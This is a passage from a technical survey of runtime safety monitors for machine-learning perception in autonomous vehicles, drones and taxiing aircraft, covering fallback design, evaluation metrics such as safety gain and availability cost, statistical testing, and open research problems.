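The F-16 has an unusually good fallback. The air above it is nearly always free, so the same manoeuvre works in almost any dive, and the terrain map and navigation data don't depend on an unconscious pilot. The taxi's software had to choose between moving and staying, and the right choice depended on what the taxi had just hit, but the software was wrong about the collision.

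A fallback should therefore depend as little as possible on whatever triggered the alarm. This is hard when the alarm concerns perception, because a car that can no longer trust its pedestrian detector still has to find a path free of pedestrians to pull over. Cofer asks whether engineers can build a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the learned component. They could for the taxiing aircraft, because satellite navigation can locate the centre line without a neural network, but no comparable instrument locates pedestrians.

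Some fallbacks are safe only in certain places. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center that ends its flight if it crosses its geofence, before it can reach a populated area. This is acceptable because the ground below is empty. The same response would be dangerous for the delivery drone above a crowded market, and hovering would help only until its battery ran out. Its planners would have to keep it within reach of a landing site throughout the flight or choose another route.

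### Returning to normal operation

The simplest rule is to return control as soon as the alarm condition clears, which Hobbs and colleagues call an *unlatched* design. This can make control switch back and forth. For example, if the drone brakes whenever it is less than 25 metres from a wall, it may drift back to 25.1 metres, return control to the faulty program and immediately fly forward again. Returning control only at a larger distance, such as 35 metres, prevents most of this switching.

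A *latched* design stays in recovery until it meets a separate release condition. The F-16's system returns control to the pilot once the flight path is clear of the ground. This is reasonable even if the pilot is still unconscious, because the system keeps monitoring the flight path and can pull up again. The taxiing aircraft's monitor compares current images with the network's training data, and the aircraft resumes normal taxiing once they are similar enough.

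The condition for resuming normal operation should match the cause of the alarm. After a gust of wind, a drone can resume its route when its speed and position are normal again. If a software fault sends the drone towards a wall, moving away doesn't fix the fault, and the program may repeat the mistake, so a restart or an engineer's approval is more suitable. After a collision, a person should check around and under an autonomous car before it moves, even just to pull over, because even that counts as a return to driving.

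## Measuring whether a monitor makes a system safer

A monitor makes a system safer only if its alarms prevent more harm than they cause, and most detection scores don't measure whether they do. Braking, landing and handing over control all have drawbacks, and after a false alarm they bring no benefit.

### Why accuracy misleads

A monitor's accuracy is the share of frames that it classifies correctly. Suppose a drone's person detector makes an error in one frame per 1,000. Its monitor catches 95% of these errors and wrongly rejects 2% of the good frames. A million frames then give these totals:

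| | Frames with an error | Good frames | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Accepted | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

The monitor's accuracy is 98.0%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99.9%. Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms (4.5%) are correct. At ten frames per second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every five seconds and a correct one every 105 seconds. For half of the alarms to be correct, it would have to raise an alarm on fewer than one good frame in 1,000.

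AUROC, the score used in many of the detector studies above, doesn't reflect the problem because it doesn't depend on how common errors are. If half of all frames contained an error, the same monitor would have the same AUROC, but 98% of its alarms would be right. When errors are much rarer than correct answers, Ferreira and colleagues therefore prefer a score based on precision, the share of alarms that are right.

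### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Sena Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures. In the simplest version, each of the model's answers is right or wrong, and the monitor accepts or rejects it:

- *Safety gain* = wrong answers rejected / all answers
- *Residual hazard* = wrong answers accepted / all answers
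- *Availability cost* = right answers rejected / all answers

Here is an invented test with 1,000 images:

| | Model wrong | Model right |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor rejects | 60 | 90 |
| Monitor accepts | 40 | 810 |

The safety gain is 6%, the residual hazard 4% and the availability cost 9%. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the model's error rate without a monitor, here 10%.

This monitor rejects 15% of the images. A monitor that rejected the same share at random would catch 15% of the errors, for a safety gain of only 1.5%. By the same comparison, a monitor that Guerin and colleagues built for a simple photo classifier did no better than chance. It had a safety gain of 7.4%, a residual hazard of 25.1% and an availability cost of 15.4%, which means it rejected about 23% of the wrong answers and about 23% of the right ones.

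The full definitions compare what happens to the whole system:

SG = average of [Rₛ(with monitor) − Rₛ(without monitor)]

RH = average of [Rₛ(perfect model) − Rₛ(with monitor)]

AC = average of [Rₘ(without monitor) − Rₘ(with monitor)]

Rₛ, the *safety return*, adds up safety scores for everything that happens after the model's answer. Rₘ, the *mission return*, does the same for progress on the task. Engineers choose the scores, so they can treat some errors as worse than others. For example, misreading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30 is more serious than misreading a limit of 30 as 20.

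In the full version, the safety gain can also be negative, for instance when a monitor rejects the only safe landing site. The simple version can't account for this because it assumes that rejecting an answer never endangers anyone.

### Errors matter more than unusual inputs

Many researchers test a monitor by mixing ordinary images with out-of-distribution ones and measuring how well it separates them. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that the test should instead measure how many of the model's errors the monitor catches.

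One of their reasons is that "out-of-distribution" (OOD) has no exact boundary. They brightened a set of small photographs step by step, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any line between ordinary and unusual images in that series is arbitrary, but each of the classifier's answers is either right or wrong. Their other reason is that even a perfect OOD detector would reject unusual images that the model handles well and accept ordinary images that the model gets wrong.

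To measure the second effect, they paired each of three image collections with nine kinds of unusual images and tested two networks on every pairing, which gave 54 scenarios. The unusual images showed unknown objects, had altered brightness or sharpness, or came from deliberate attacks. Because the researchers knew which images were unusual, they could simulate a perfect OOD detector. It should do best on unknown objects, since the model can never name them correctly. Yet in more than half of the unknown-object scenarios, it missed over 7% of the model's errors. It did worse on the altered and attacked images.

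Even the 7% is too favorable, because it depends on the share of test images that show unknown objects. If a test has 10,000 ordinary images, of which the classifier gets 6.3% wrong, and 10,000 images of unknown objects, all of which it gets wrong, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of the 10,630 errors, or 94%. If only 1% of 10,000 images show unknown objects, the classifier makes 100 errors on those and about 624 on ordinary images, so the same detector catches 14%.

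The choice of test also changed the ranking of six published monitors. Box abstraction, which stores the range of a network's internal values in training, caught the largest share of model errors but did not stand out at detecting unusual images. Guérin and colleagues also improved this monitor by leaving out training images that the model had misclassified, because a few such images can greatly widen the stored ranges. Across the 54 scenarios, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with precision unchanged at 68%.

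The argument is convincing for scoring monitors, but the test set should still include unusual images. A monitor that catches errors in sunshine may miss them in fog, and engineers will find this out only if they test it on foggy images.

### The runway study

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues applied these measures to their runway detector using LARD, a public collection of images of landing approaches. After removing images outside the ODD, they trained on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and validated on 1,458 images of five other runways. They kept all images of each runway in one set because those images are so similar that splitting them between training and validation would have overstated the model's performance.

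The model was YOLOv5-n, a small version of the YOLOv5 object detector that suits onboard computers. The test set had 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, one runway per image. The model's output for an image counted as wrong if it missed the runway or reported one that wasn't there. A detection counted as correct only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together, a stricter threshold than the more common 50%.

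By this standard, 20.2% of the images contained an error. (The published figures don't quite agree, since the model is also said to have found 78.1% of the runways, which would make at least 21.9% of the images wrong.)

Their three monitors worked in sequence: the ODD check on position and attitude, the OOD check on four image properties, and box abstraction as the out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitor. The last column of this table follows from the others:

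| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
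| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard from 20.2% to 10.5%, but they wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images. The reduction was only slightly larger than chance would give. The monitors rejected 40.8% of the images in total, and rejecting that many at random would have left a residual hazard of 12.0%. The model was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two didn't improve that figure.

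Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain of 9.7% nearly matches the 12.7% sum of their separate gains. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors. Three monitors with the same individual rates that caught errors independently would have caught 51%. So the monitors don't all catch the same errors, but monitors that rejected images at random would overlap just as little.

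The ODD monitor is meant to keep the detector from operating outside its approved conditions, whether or not the detector's answer is right. But the measures penalize the monitor each time it rejects a right answer for this reason.

### When a residual hazard of zero means little

The researchers then added artificial brightness, noise, fog and two kinds of blur to the test images, at three strengths each. They left out the ODD monitor, since none of these changes affects the aircraft's recorded position. Here are some results for the OOD monitor alone:

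| Change to the images | Errors without a monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Gaussian noise | 31.9% | 31.9% | 0% | 67.9% | 99.8% |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 0% | 18.4% | 100% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42.1% | 42.1% | 0% | 57.9% | 100% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 1.2% | 66.6% | 94.7% |
| Medium frosted-glass blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 32.7% | 13.4% | 19.4% |

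With light noise, the residual hazard is zero because the monitor rejected practically every image, including the two-thirds that the model got right. Switching the model off would also have reduced the hazard to zero. The availability cost is lower with strong noise only because the model gave few correct answers for the monitor to reject. On images with medium frosted-glass blur, the monitor caught fewer errors than rejecting the same share of images at random, which would have given a safety gain of 7.5%.

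Under strong noise, the model was wrong on 82% of all images but on only 36% of the images that the OMS monitor rejected. This is probably because the monitor examines the internal values behind each detected runway, so it has nothing to examine when noise makes the model miss the runway altogether.

Dario and colleagues consider the out-of-distribution monitor's high rejection rates acceptable because corrupted images are rare in practice. That is reasonable for fog, which their operational design domain excludes anyway, but less so for slight noise, which the model mostly handles. Overall, they conclude that the monitors still reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

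### Running the same scenario with and without the monitor

A simulator can repeat exactly the same scene with the monitor on and off, which can help show whether the monitor would have kept someone from being hurt. Counting the images the perception model gets wrong doesn't show this. Ferreira and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which simulation revealed safety violations that tests of the perception model alone had missed.

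Guerin and colleagues did this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. They ran 53 simulations, most of them with corrupted camera images. The monitor braked if the image contrast was too low or if detections changed implausibly between frames:

| What the researchers scored | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors in single frames | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
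| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80.0% |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors when scored by frame, with few false alarms. Over whole runs, it prevented about four of eight accidents but cut the car's driving time by 80%. The loss was this large because each run ended at the first alarm, so even a small false-alarm rate per frame could cut a run short. If 6.5% of frames caused a false alarm independently, the car would drive for only about 15 of the 220 frames in a run. A real car could resume after a false alarm, so its passengers would lose less than 80% of their driving time.

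### The drone that rejected good landing sites

*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) studies a drone that has to land in a city after a failure. A neural network labels every pixel of a camera image with a category such as road, building or tree, and the software ranks possible landing zones. The monitor checks the best zone first and moves down the list until it accepts one. If it rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute where it is.

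The researchers gave each zone a true hazard score from 0 to 1. Any zone containing a road, car or building scored 1, and other zones scored at most 0.5. The monitor's safety gain was how much it lowered the hazard score of the zone finally chosen.

The simplest monitor ran the network again on a full-resolution picture of the zone. Another version also rejected a zone if the network gave substantial probability to both a safe and an unsafe label. The slowest added Monte Carlo dropout, with ten runs of the network on each zone it checked. On 70 images with a simulated camera fault that shifts pixels, the results were:

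| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full resolution | 69.5% | 14.1% | 0.134 | 2.3 s |
| Full resolution and label check | 80.8% | 25.4% | 0.053 | 3.1 s |
| All three methods | 82.1% | 26.7% | 0.053 | 42.2 s |

The stricter monitors caught more unsafe zones than the simplest monitor but made the landing less safe, because they also rejected more good zones and the drone then had to use a worse zone or the parachute. Stricter checking did help on images with altered brightness, where adding the label check raised the safety gain from 0.144 to 0.164. The 42 seconds would themselves be a hazard for a drone with a failing battery.

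Even the best of these monitors, the full-resolution check, removed only about a third of the hazard that the landing software had left. When the metrics paper evaluated it on all 420 original and altered images, the safety gain was 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212.

### Aircraft taxiing

The taxiing aircraft is a more favourable case. Cofer deliberately used badly trained networks, such as one trained only on morning images and then used to steer in the afternoon. Ferreira and colleagues report that the monitors prevented every runway exit in the experiments for *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), the conference paper on this system. Cofer's slides compare individual runs with and without the monitors but don't count unnecessary stops, although the team wanted to minimise them.

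Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, simulated a similar aircraft with a network trained on clear mornings. Each of 20 runs began in clear weather, with rain starting after 20 seconds, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time. They set their monitor's threshold using trial runs in the new conditions and aim for a guarantee over a complete run, not over single images. Even if a monitor misses a dangerous error in only 0.1% of steps, there is a 63% chance of at least one miss in 1,000 steps, assuming the misses are independent.

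Engineers can also calculate the effect of a monitor. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, replaced the camera and network of an experimental Boeing taxiing system with a table of probabilities taken from the network's answers on 11,108 images. For example, when the aircraft's heading was straight, the network classified it correctly 67.5% of the time. A model checker then computed the probability that the aircraft would ever stray more than 8 metres from the centre line or turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

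Their monitor accepted 82.1% of the images. After a rejection, the system takes another picture, and it gives up after a set number of rejections in a row. With a limit of three and independent images, it would give up at 0.6% of steps, which gives a 44% chance of giving up within 100 steps. Successive images of the same taxiway look alike, so rejections will cluster and the true figure could be quite different. The calculation also assumes that operating conditions match the test images, so it doesn't apply to Sinha's case of sudden rain.

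Errors in the simulator carry over into any comparison made with it. On a real road, nobody knows at the time which of the model's outputs are wrong. Ferreira and colleagues note that engineers have to record the sensor data, label it later and repeat the evaluation as conditions change.

### Why few perception errors matter

Salvi and colleagues classed only about 0.5% of their images as containing a hazardous miss, although the detector missed some object in about 41%. In their example of a stopped car ahead, the tracking software keeps tracking a detected car until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five more misses lead to a crash. At ten frames per second, the detector must therefore miss the car for 1.4 seconds before a crash results.

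If misses were independent, even a detector that missed the car in 40% of frames would miss it 14 times in a row only about three times in a million. The dangerous errors are therefore the persistent ones, but a score based on single frames gives 14 scattered misses the same weight as 14 consecutive ones.

Hazardous errors are also too rare to test a monitor well. Salvi and colleagues trained a neural network to detect them, and it caught about 11 of the 13 in the test. But it also rejected 77% of the images without a hazardous miss, and rejecting images at random at that rate would catch ten of the 13 on average.

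### How much testing a rare failure requires

Suppose engineers want to show that a system fails dangerously less than λ times per hour. If failures are independent and occur at a constant rate, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, they need a failure-free test so long that a system with rate λ would pass it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = 3.0/λ

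| Rate to rule out | Failure-free hours needed | One vehicle, running day and night | 1,000 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| One per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| One per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | 342 years |

A single failure during the test raises the requirement from 3.0/λ to 4.7/λ.

Testing the model and the monitor separately takes about as long as testing the whole system if the failures come from ordinary operation. Suppose the model fails once per 1,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, so that the system fails dangerously once per 100,000 hours. Confirming that rate by testing the whole system takes 300,000 hours. To show, again with 95% confidence, that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of failures, it must catch 299 failures in a row (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Collecting that many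 failures in ordinary operation takes about 299,000 hours.

Separate testing saves time only if engineers can provoke failures that resemble real ones. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) describes a way to do this for a runway detector. A flight simulator generates approaches at angles from 1 to 7 degrees and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, including some that would be dangerous to fly. Engineers can use historical flight data to estimate how often each condition occurs. If the detector failed on half of all approaches steeper than 6 degrees, but only one approach in 10,000 was that steep, those approaches would add 0.005 percentage points to the failure rate. A thousand ordinary test flights would probably include no approaches that steep. The estimate covers only the conditions that the engineers vary, so varying angle and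 distance won't show how well the detector works with a low sun on a wet runway.

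## Open research problems

Four groups of researchers have published lists of unsolved problems, compiled in very different ways. In 2019, Sánchez, Gerardo Schneider and colleagues collected 47 challenges for a European research network in *A Survey of Challenges for Runtime Verification from Advanced Application Domains*. They reviewed seven areas, from distributed systems to legal contracts, and don't claim that the list is complete. Daniel Schneider and colleagues at Fraunhofer IESE described their own institute's programme, so their open problems are mostly gaps in one design. Troubitsyna and colleagues summarised a week of discussions among 38 specialists at Schloss Dagstuhl, without attributing statements to individuals. Ferreira and colleagues searched the literature on each step of building a monitor and found steps that few people had studied.

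The next table shows which problems each group considers open. For the 2019 survey, it covers only the challenges for distributed and physical systems.

| Problem | Sánchez and colleagues | Schneider and colleagues | Troubitsyna and colleagues | Ferreira and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk factors and the safety criterion | No | Yes | In part | In part |
| Assurance of learned components and their monitors | In part | Yes | Yes | In part |
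| Shared causes of failure | In part | No | Yes | No |
| From component scores to system safety | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Acceptable risk | No | No | Yes | No |
| Shared benchmarks | No | No | In part | Yes |
| Limited computing power | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Assuring learned components is the only problem that all four groups raise. Their agreement is not fully independent, because the Fraunhofer paper and the perception survey each have an author who also contributed to the Dagstuhl report. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, drew up a newer agenda from a workshop of 30 people. They also want guarantees for whole systems that contain learned parts, and add that the lack of shared benchmarks slows the move from research to practice.

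Limited computing power is mainly a problem for the monitor's developers. The other six problems in the table each involve more than one part of the system, so a team can improve its own component without solving them.

### What to observe and where to draw the line

Schneider and colleagues call two questions unsolved: which factors a system must observe to manage its own risk, and which combinations of those factors are unsafe. The answers must cover several time spans. For the delivery drone, the risk over the next few seconds depends on the distance to a wall, the risk over the next few minutes on the wind and the crowd below, and the risk over the whole mission on the battery and the available landing sites.

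A limit that is sensible over one time span can give the wrong answer over another. Suppose the drone may seriously injure someone on at most one in a million 20-minute deliveries. Divided evenly, that allows a risk of 0.05 in a million per minute. Here are two possible routes, with invented numbers:

| Route | Time | Risk per minute | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across a busy road | 0.5 minutes | 0.2 in a million | 0.10 in a million |
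| Around it | 4 minutes | 0.04 in a million | 0.16 in a million |

The per-minute risk limit rules out the crossing and permits the detour, even though the detour is more dangerous overall. A limit on risk over the whole mission would favour the crossing, but it would also let the drone take all the risk it is allowed in a single second.

Time to collision and RSS cover the next few seconds. They leave out how road users react to one another, which matters over longer periods. In 2017, Cailliau and van Lamsweerde applied a method to ambulance dispatching that connects short and long time spans (described in Mahdavi Hezavehi, 2025, *State of the Art on Self-adaptive Systems*). Engineers draw a tree of goals and the obstacles to them. During operation, software measures how often the basic obstacles occur, calculates how this affects the main goals, and switches to other countermeasures if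 the system would meet those goals too rarely. Engineers must still think of the obstacles in advance.

Self-adaptive systems change their own configuration while running, usually with the same monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop as dynamic risk management. In an essay, Mahdavi Hezavehi found that most choose changes by expected benefit, some also consider cost, and estimated risk is "rarely considered". The essay gives no counts. The systems it lists as considering only benefit include a project that keeps small drones safe by stabilising them, holding them in a waiting pattern or landing them, so some of these systems pursue safety without estimating risk. Even so, the researchers who have worked longest with this loop have little experience of using it to control risk.

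The problem will be solved when independent teams analysing the same drone choose mostly the same factors, and when situations they rate as safe lead to harm no more often than they predicted, whether measured over seconds, minutes or whole missions.

### Trusting the layer that manages risk

Safety standards set *integrity levels*, such as levels c and d for the tractor, and require measures for each level. These measures work well for conventional software, whose faults engineers understand. A learned risk model, however, can run exactly as programmed and still rate a dangerous junction as safe. The Dagstuhl specialists concluded that nobody yet has a theory of how learned models fail that engineers could use to decide what to test and control.

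The usual remedy, as in ASTM's run-time assurance, is to make a separate monitor responsible for safety. According to *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020), the general standard IEC 61508 requires sufficient independence between a learned component and such a monitor. But a monitor that is also learned has the same problem. The Dagstuhl specialists classed AI-based monitors as "blue-sky" research.

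Another open problem is how to settle disagreements between a detector and its monitor. If the detector reports an empty road and the monitor reports an obstacle, either could be wrong. Software might compare both reports with a detailed map, or check which one fits the way objects normally move, but that software could also fail.

Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, offer a partial solution, in which a learned planner proposes actions but can't approve them:

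1. The planner proposes an action.
2. A verified checker tests it against the safety constraints.
3. If the action fails, the checker sends the planner the constraints, such as the position of an obstacle it missed, and the planner tries again.
4. The car carries out the new action if it passes. Otherwise, it performs a safe fallback such as braking.

The chosen action is provably always safe if the checker never approves an unsafe action and a safe fallback always exists. A learned risk manager could work the same way, so that its mistakes would cause delays without making the system unsafe. This works for constraints that software can check, such as the distance to a wall, but not for judgements such as whether a child is about to run into the road.

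*Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*, the abstract for a 2022 DATE conference session, asks whether algorithms should determine integrity levels at runtime. A component's integrity level depends on how engineers developed it, so a vehicle can't raise that level on the road, but it can work out which level the situation requires. The baler already does this when it requires a more reliable tractor near houses, but experts approved both levels in advance, and the baler only has to establish where it is. If the required level instead depended on a learned model's estimate of the number of bystanders, an underestimate could remove a necessary protection, so the model itself would have to meet the stricter level.

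A full solution would have to limit dangerous errors in learned risk models as reliably as current standards limit them in conventional software. Otherwise, engineers would have to prove that the models' errors can only make the system too cautious, and that this excess caution is safe.

### Monitors that fail together with what they monitor

Like two barriers that both fail in heavy rain, a monitor and the function it watches can fail from the same cause, so multiplying their failure rates can give far too low a result. Suppose the function fails f times per hour, and a share c of those failures has a cause that also blinds the monitor. If the monitor misses a share m of the remaining failures, the rate of undetected failures is

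f × (c + (1 − c)m)

The next table gives undetected failures per million hours for a function that fails once per 1,000 hours:

| Failures with a shared cause | Monitor misses 1 in 1,000 of the others | Monitor misses 1 in 10,000 of the others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 1% | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 100.9 | 100.1 |

If 1% of the failures have a shared cause, the true rate is 11 times the product of the system's failure rate and the monitor's miss rate. Making the monitor ten times better at catching the other failures then lowers the true rate by only 8%.

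Engineers can't easily measure c because they can provoke only the causes they have thought of. The shared cause might be a camera, a set of training photographs or a power supply. It might also be a network, but Sánchez and colleagues note that most research on monitoring distributed systems assumes that computers don't crash and messages arrive intact.

The Dagstuhl specialists warned against claiming that two components are diverse without proof that they differ enough. They did not settle whether several unreliable learned components can form a reliable system, as redundant conventional parts can.

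Bansal and colleagues have worked out when a safety layer may use information from learned components. Their safety layer detects obstacles with lidar and a geometric method. It is certain to find any obstacle at distance x that is at least kx + b high, where k and b depend on the sensor and the method. An earlier version stopped the car for any critical obstacle that the learned detector had missed, without considering lanes. The new version gets lane boundaries from a learned lane detector. It brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for those in neighbouring lanes and ignores the rest.

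This provably preserves the original guarantee if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. A fault in the learned obstacle detector alone then can't make the car act unsafely. The guarantee fails if the safety layer uses a processing step that also feeds the obstacle detector. Suppose a fault in that step has corrupted the obstacle detector. If the fault has a 20% chance of reaching the safety layer, and a faulty obstacle detector has a 50% chance of causing an unsafe action, the risk rises from zero to 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%.

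If the lane and obstacle detectors both fail, neither version guarantees safety. With the same figures, and a 10% chance that the lane fault by itself causes an unsafe action, the formulas give these probabilities:

| Design | Chance of an unsafe action when both detectors fail |
|---|---|
| No safety layer | 55% |
| Safety layer that uses the lane detector | 19% |
| Safety layer that doesn't use it | 10% |

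The proof doesn't show how often both detectors will fail. Under its definition, two detectors are independent if neither uses the other's output, even if they share a camera. In the simulated car, one learned driving system computed both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. The researchers also assume that the sensors work, the lane boundaries are correct and all obstacles are stationary, which excludes many of the shared causes of failure that matter on a real road.

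Engineers still need a measured upper limit on c for a real monitor and the function it watches, and a way to predict how that limit changes when the two share another sensor or data set.

### From component scores to system safety

A manufacturer that must keep injuries below a certain rate needs to calculate how good its pedestrian detector must be, and how many injuries to expect given the detector's test results. Neither calculation is possible in general. The Dagstuhl specialists called a "safety metric" for a learned component a contradiction, because safety is a property of the whole system. Ferreira and colleagues describe determining how perception errors affect system safety as an unsolved problem.

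Two detectors with the same score can pose very different risks. Suppose each misses 1% of pedestrians, and 1% of pedestrians first appear when the car must brake immediately. A detector whose misses are spread evenly will miss one of these urgent cases once in 10,000 pedestrian encounters, while a detector that misses exactly the urgent cases will miss one once in 100.

The most complete calculations, such as the model checker's analysis of the taxiing aircraft, cover narrow tasks. Guerin and colleagues proposed measures that can compare whole systems, but only after engineers have observed or simulated the outcomes. In the runway study, Dario and colleagues counted wrong images rather than accidents.

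Some companies avoid the calculation by extrapolating from distance driven. According to the Dagstuhl report, they drive some miles with a safety driver and more without one, then use the record to predict a longer distance without a crash. One crash undermines the prediction, and the company may then argue that the crash doesn't count or that the next software version fixes the cause. The specialists discussed using the safety case as a starting estimate and updating each of its claims as components fail on the road. This would use much more of the evidence, but component failures are often correlated, and nobody has settled how to combine confidence in the separate claims.

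Software agents have the same gap. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) finds that most monitoring papers specify local safeguards but don't connect requirements, simulation, runtime evidence and audit records. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a rule by Marín and Chaudhary that allows an action only if the agent's capacity exceeds a limit on unobserved risk by a safety margin. Neither this rule nor the other approach *CENTRY* reviews divides the risk among components, so an operator can't tell which component needs repair.

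A good test of any solution would be to measure the components, predict how often the whole system will cause harm in a new set of simulated or closed-track runs, and then carry out the runs to check the prediction.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

Methods for aligning a system's everyday risk decisions, such as how fast to pass a school, with people's values still need research. Someone has to set the limit that the risk estimate must not exceed, and engineers who do this by choosing weights in a program make a moral decision that the public may never hear about. In SafeTRANS's *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement* ("artificial morality in dynamic risk management"), Adler argues that the way a system balances risks against each other and against benefits is part of its morality. Adler distinguishes this balancing from the well-known dilemmas in which a car must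 choose whom to hit, which are far less common than everyday choices.

The definition of risk affects which trade-offs an autonomous system can make. DATE contrasts a definition based on the probability and severity of harm with one from international standards, "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Under the second, a late parcel is also a risk, so a drone could accept a small chance of injuring someone in order to deliver on time.

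Acceptable risk is hardest to define when a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD). The tests behind its safety case no longer apply, and every available action may exceed the normal risk limit. For example, in sudden heavy rain on a motorway, both stopping and driving on to the next exit are dangerous. The Dagstuhl specialists found no shared understanding of what risk is acceptable in such situations, and they criticised companies for specifying ODDs inconsistently.

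A limit on acceptable risk has to cover how often a vehicle leaves its operational design domain (ODD) as well as what it does next, so a rule to take the least dangerous option isn't enough. Suppose each exit from the ODD carries a one-in-10,000 chance of serious injury, even when the car takes the least dangerous option. A car that leaves its ODD once per 1,000 hours would average one serious injury per 10 million hours from these exits, while a car that leaves every ten hours would average one per 100,000 hours.

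Averages can also hide a transfer of risk between groups. If automated cars changed a city's yearly road deaths from 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians to 50 and 30, total deaths would fall by a fifth, but pedestrian deaths would rise by half. The Dagstuhl specialists therefore consider a purely statistical average insufficient. They also want decisions to reflect uncertainty. A car expected to injure half as many people as human drivers may still be unacceptable if the plausible range extends to three times as many.

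*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) treats acceptance criteria for advanced AI as an open problem. As an example of an industry with published limits, it cites the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant and year is "unacceptable" and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". The paper also warns against comparing each new AI system with a shifting baseline. If regulators accepted every system that was at most 5% riskier than its predecessor, the risk could rise by 63% over ten generations.

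The UN regulation's comparison with a competent and careful human driver is a starting point for a rule. The Dagstuhl specialists thought the comparison could help judge an accident afterwards, but they doubted anyone could build a complete model of that driver before release. A workable rule would come from a public authority, set limits for total risk, ODD exits and particular groups, and lead two manufacturers to the same decision in the same situation.

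### Shared tests for monitors

Ferreira and colleagues call for a common benchmark that covers several kinds of autonomous system, so that results from different teams can be compared. Labelled images alone would not be enough, because an alarm changes what the vehicle does and therefore what its camera sees next. A fair test also has to use the same fallback for every monitor, since otherwise a worse monitor might score higher because it was paired with better brakes.

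*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, found no single test set-up that covers the whole process by which a system decides at runtime whether to allow an action. It also treats timing as part of safety, so a benchmark should penalise a correct alarm that comes too late.

Some shared test environments already exist. Farrell and colleagues describe a US National Institute of Standards and Technology competition in which teams control robots in a simulated warehouse. Researchers used it to monitor the distance between a person and a robot hanging from a ceiling gantry. Another project built monitors for a robot arm that grasps space debris, a system with 20 requirements. The monitors detected deliberately injected faults. Tests on a physical arm also exposed problems with requirements that had seemed satisfied in simulation, so a benchmark that ran only in simulation would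 have missed them.

A useful benchmark would give every team the same vehicle, fallback and computing power. It would keep some of the provoked failures secret until the final test and report harm, lost availability and warning time separately. It should also include physical trials to check whether the simulator rankings hold on real hardware.

### The case against more runtime machinery

This research could make systems more complicated without making them safer. Ferreira and colleagues consider simplicity a key characteristic of a safety monitor, yet many proposed solutions add learned models, risk calculations and rules for resolving conflicts, each of which needs its own assurance. Farrell and colleagues find it difficult to balance redundancy and independence against complexity, and the Dagstuhl specialists warned that monitors may restrict a system too much.

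False alarms add up as well. Suppose a car has ten monitors, and each causes one unnecessary emergency stop per 1,000 hours. Together they cause about one every 100 hours. If one in 10,000 of these stops leads to a rear-end collision that injures someone, the false alarms cause one injury per million hours, and the monitors are worthwhile only if they prevent more harm than that. A lower speed limit or a smaller ODD might give the same protection without new software.

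Schneider and colleagues admit that runtime methods require additional engineering. They argue that the simple, conventional layer underneath is still responsible for safety, and that without runtime information designers would have to return to worst-case assumptions.

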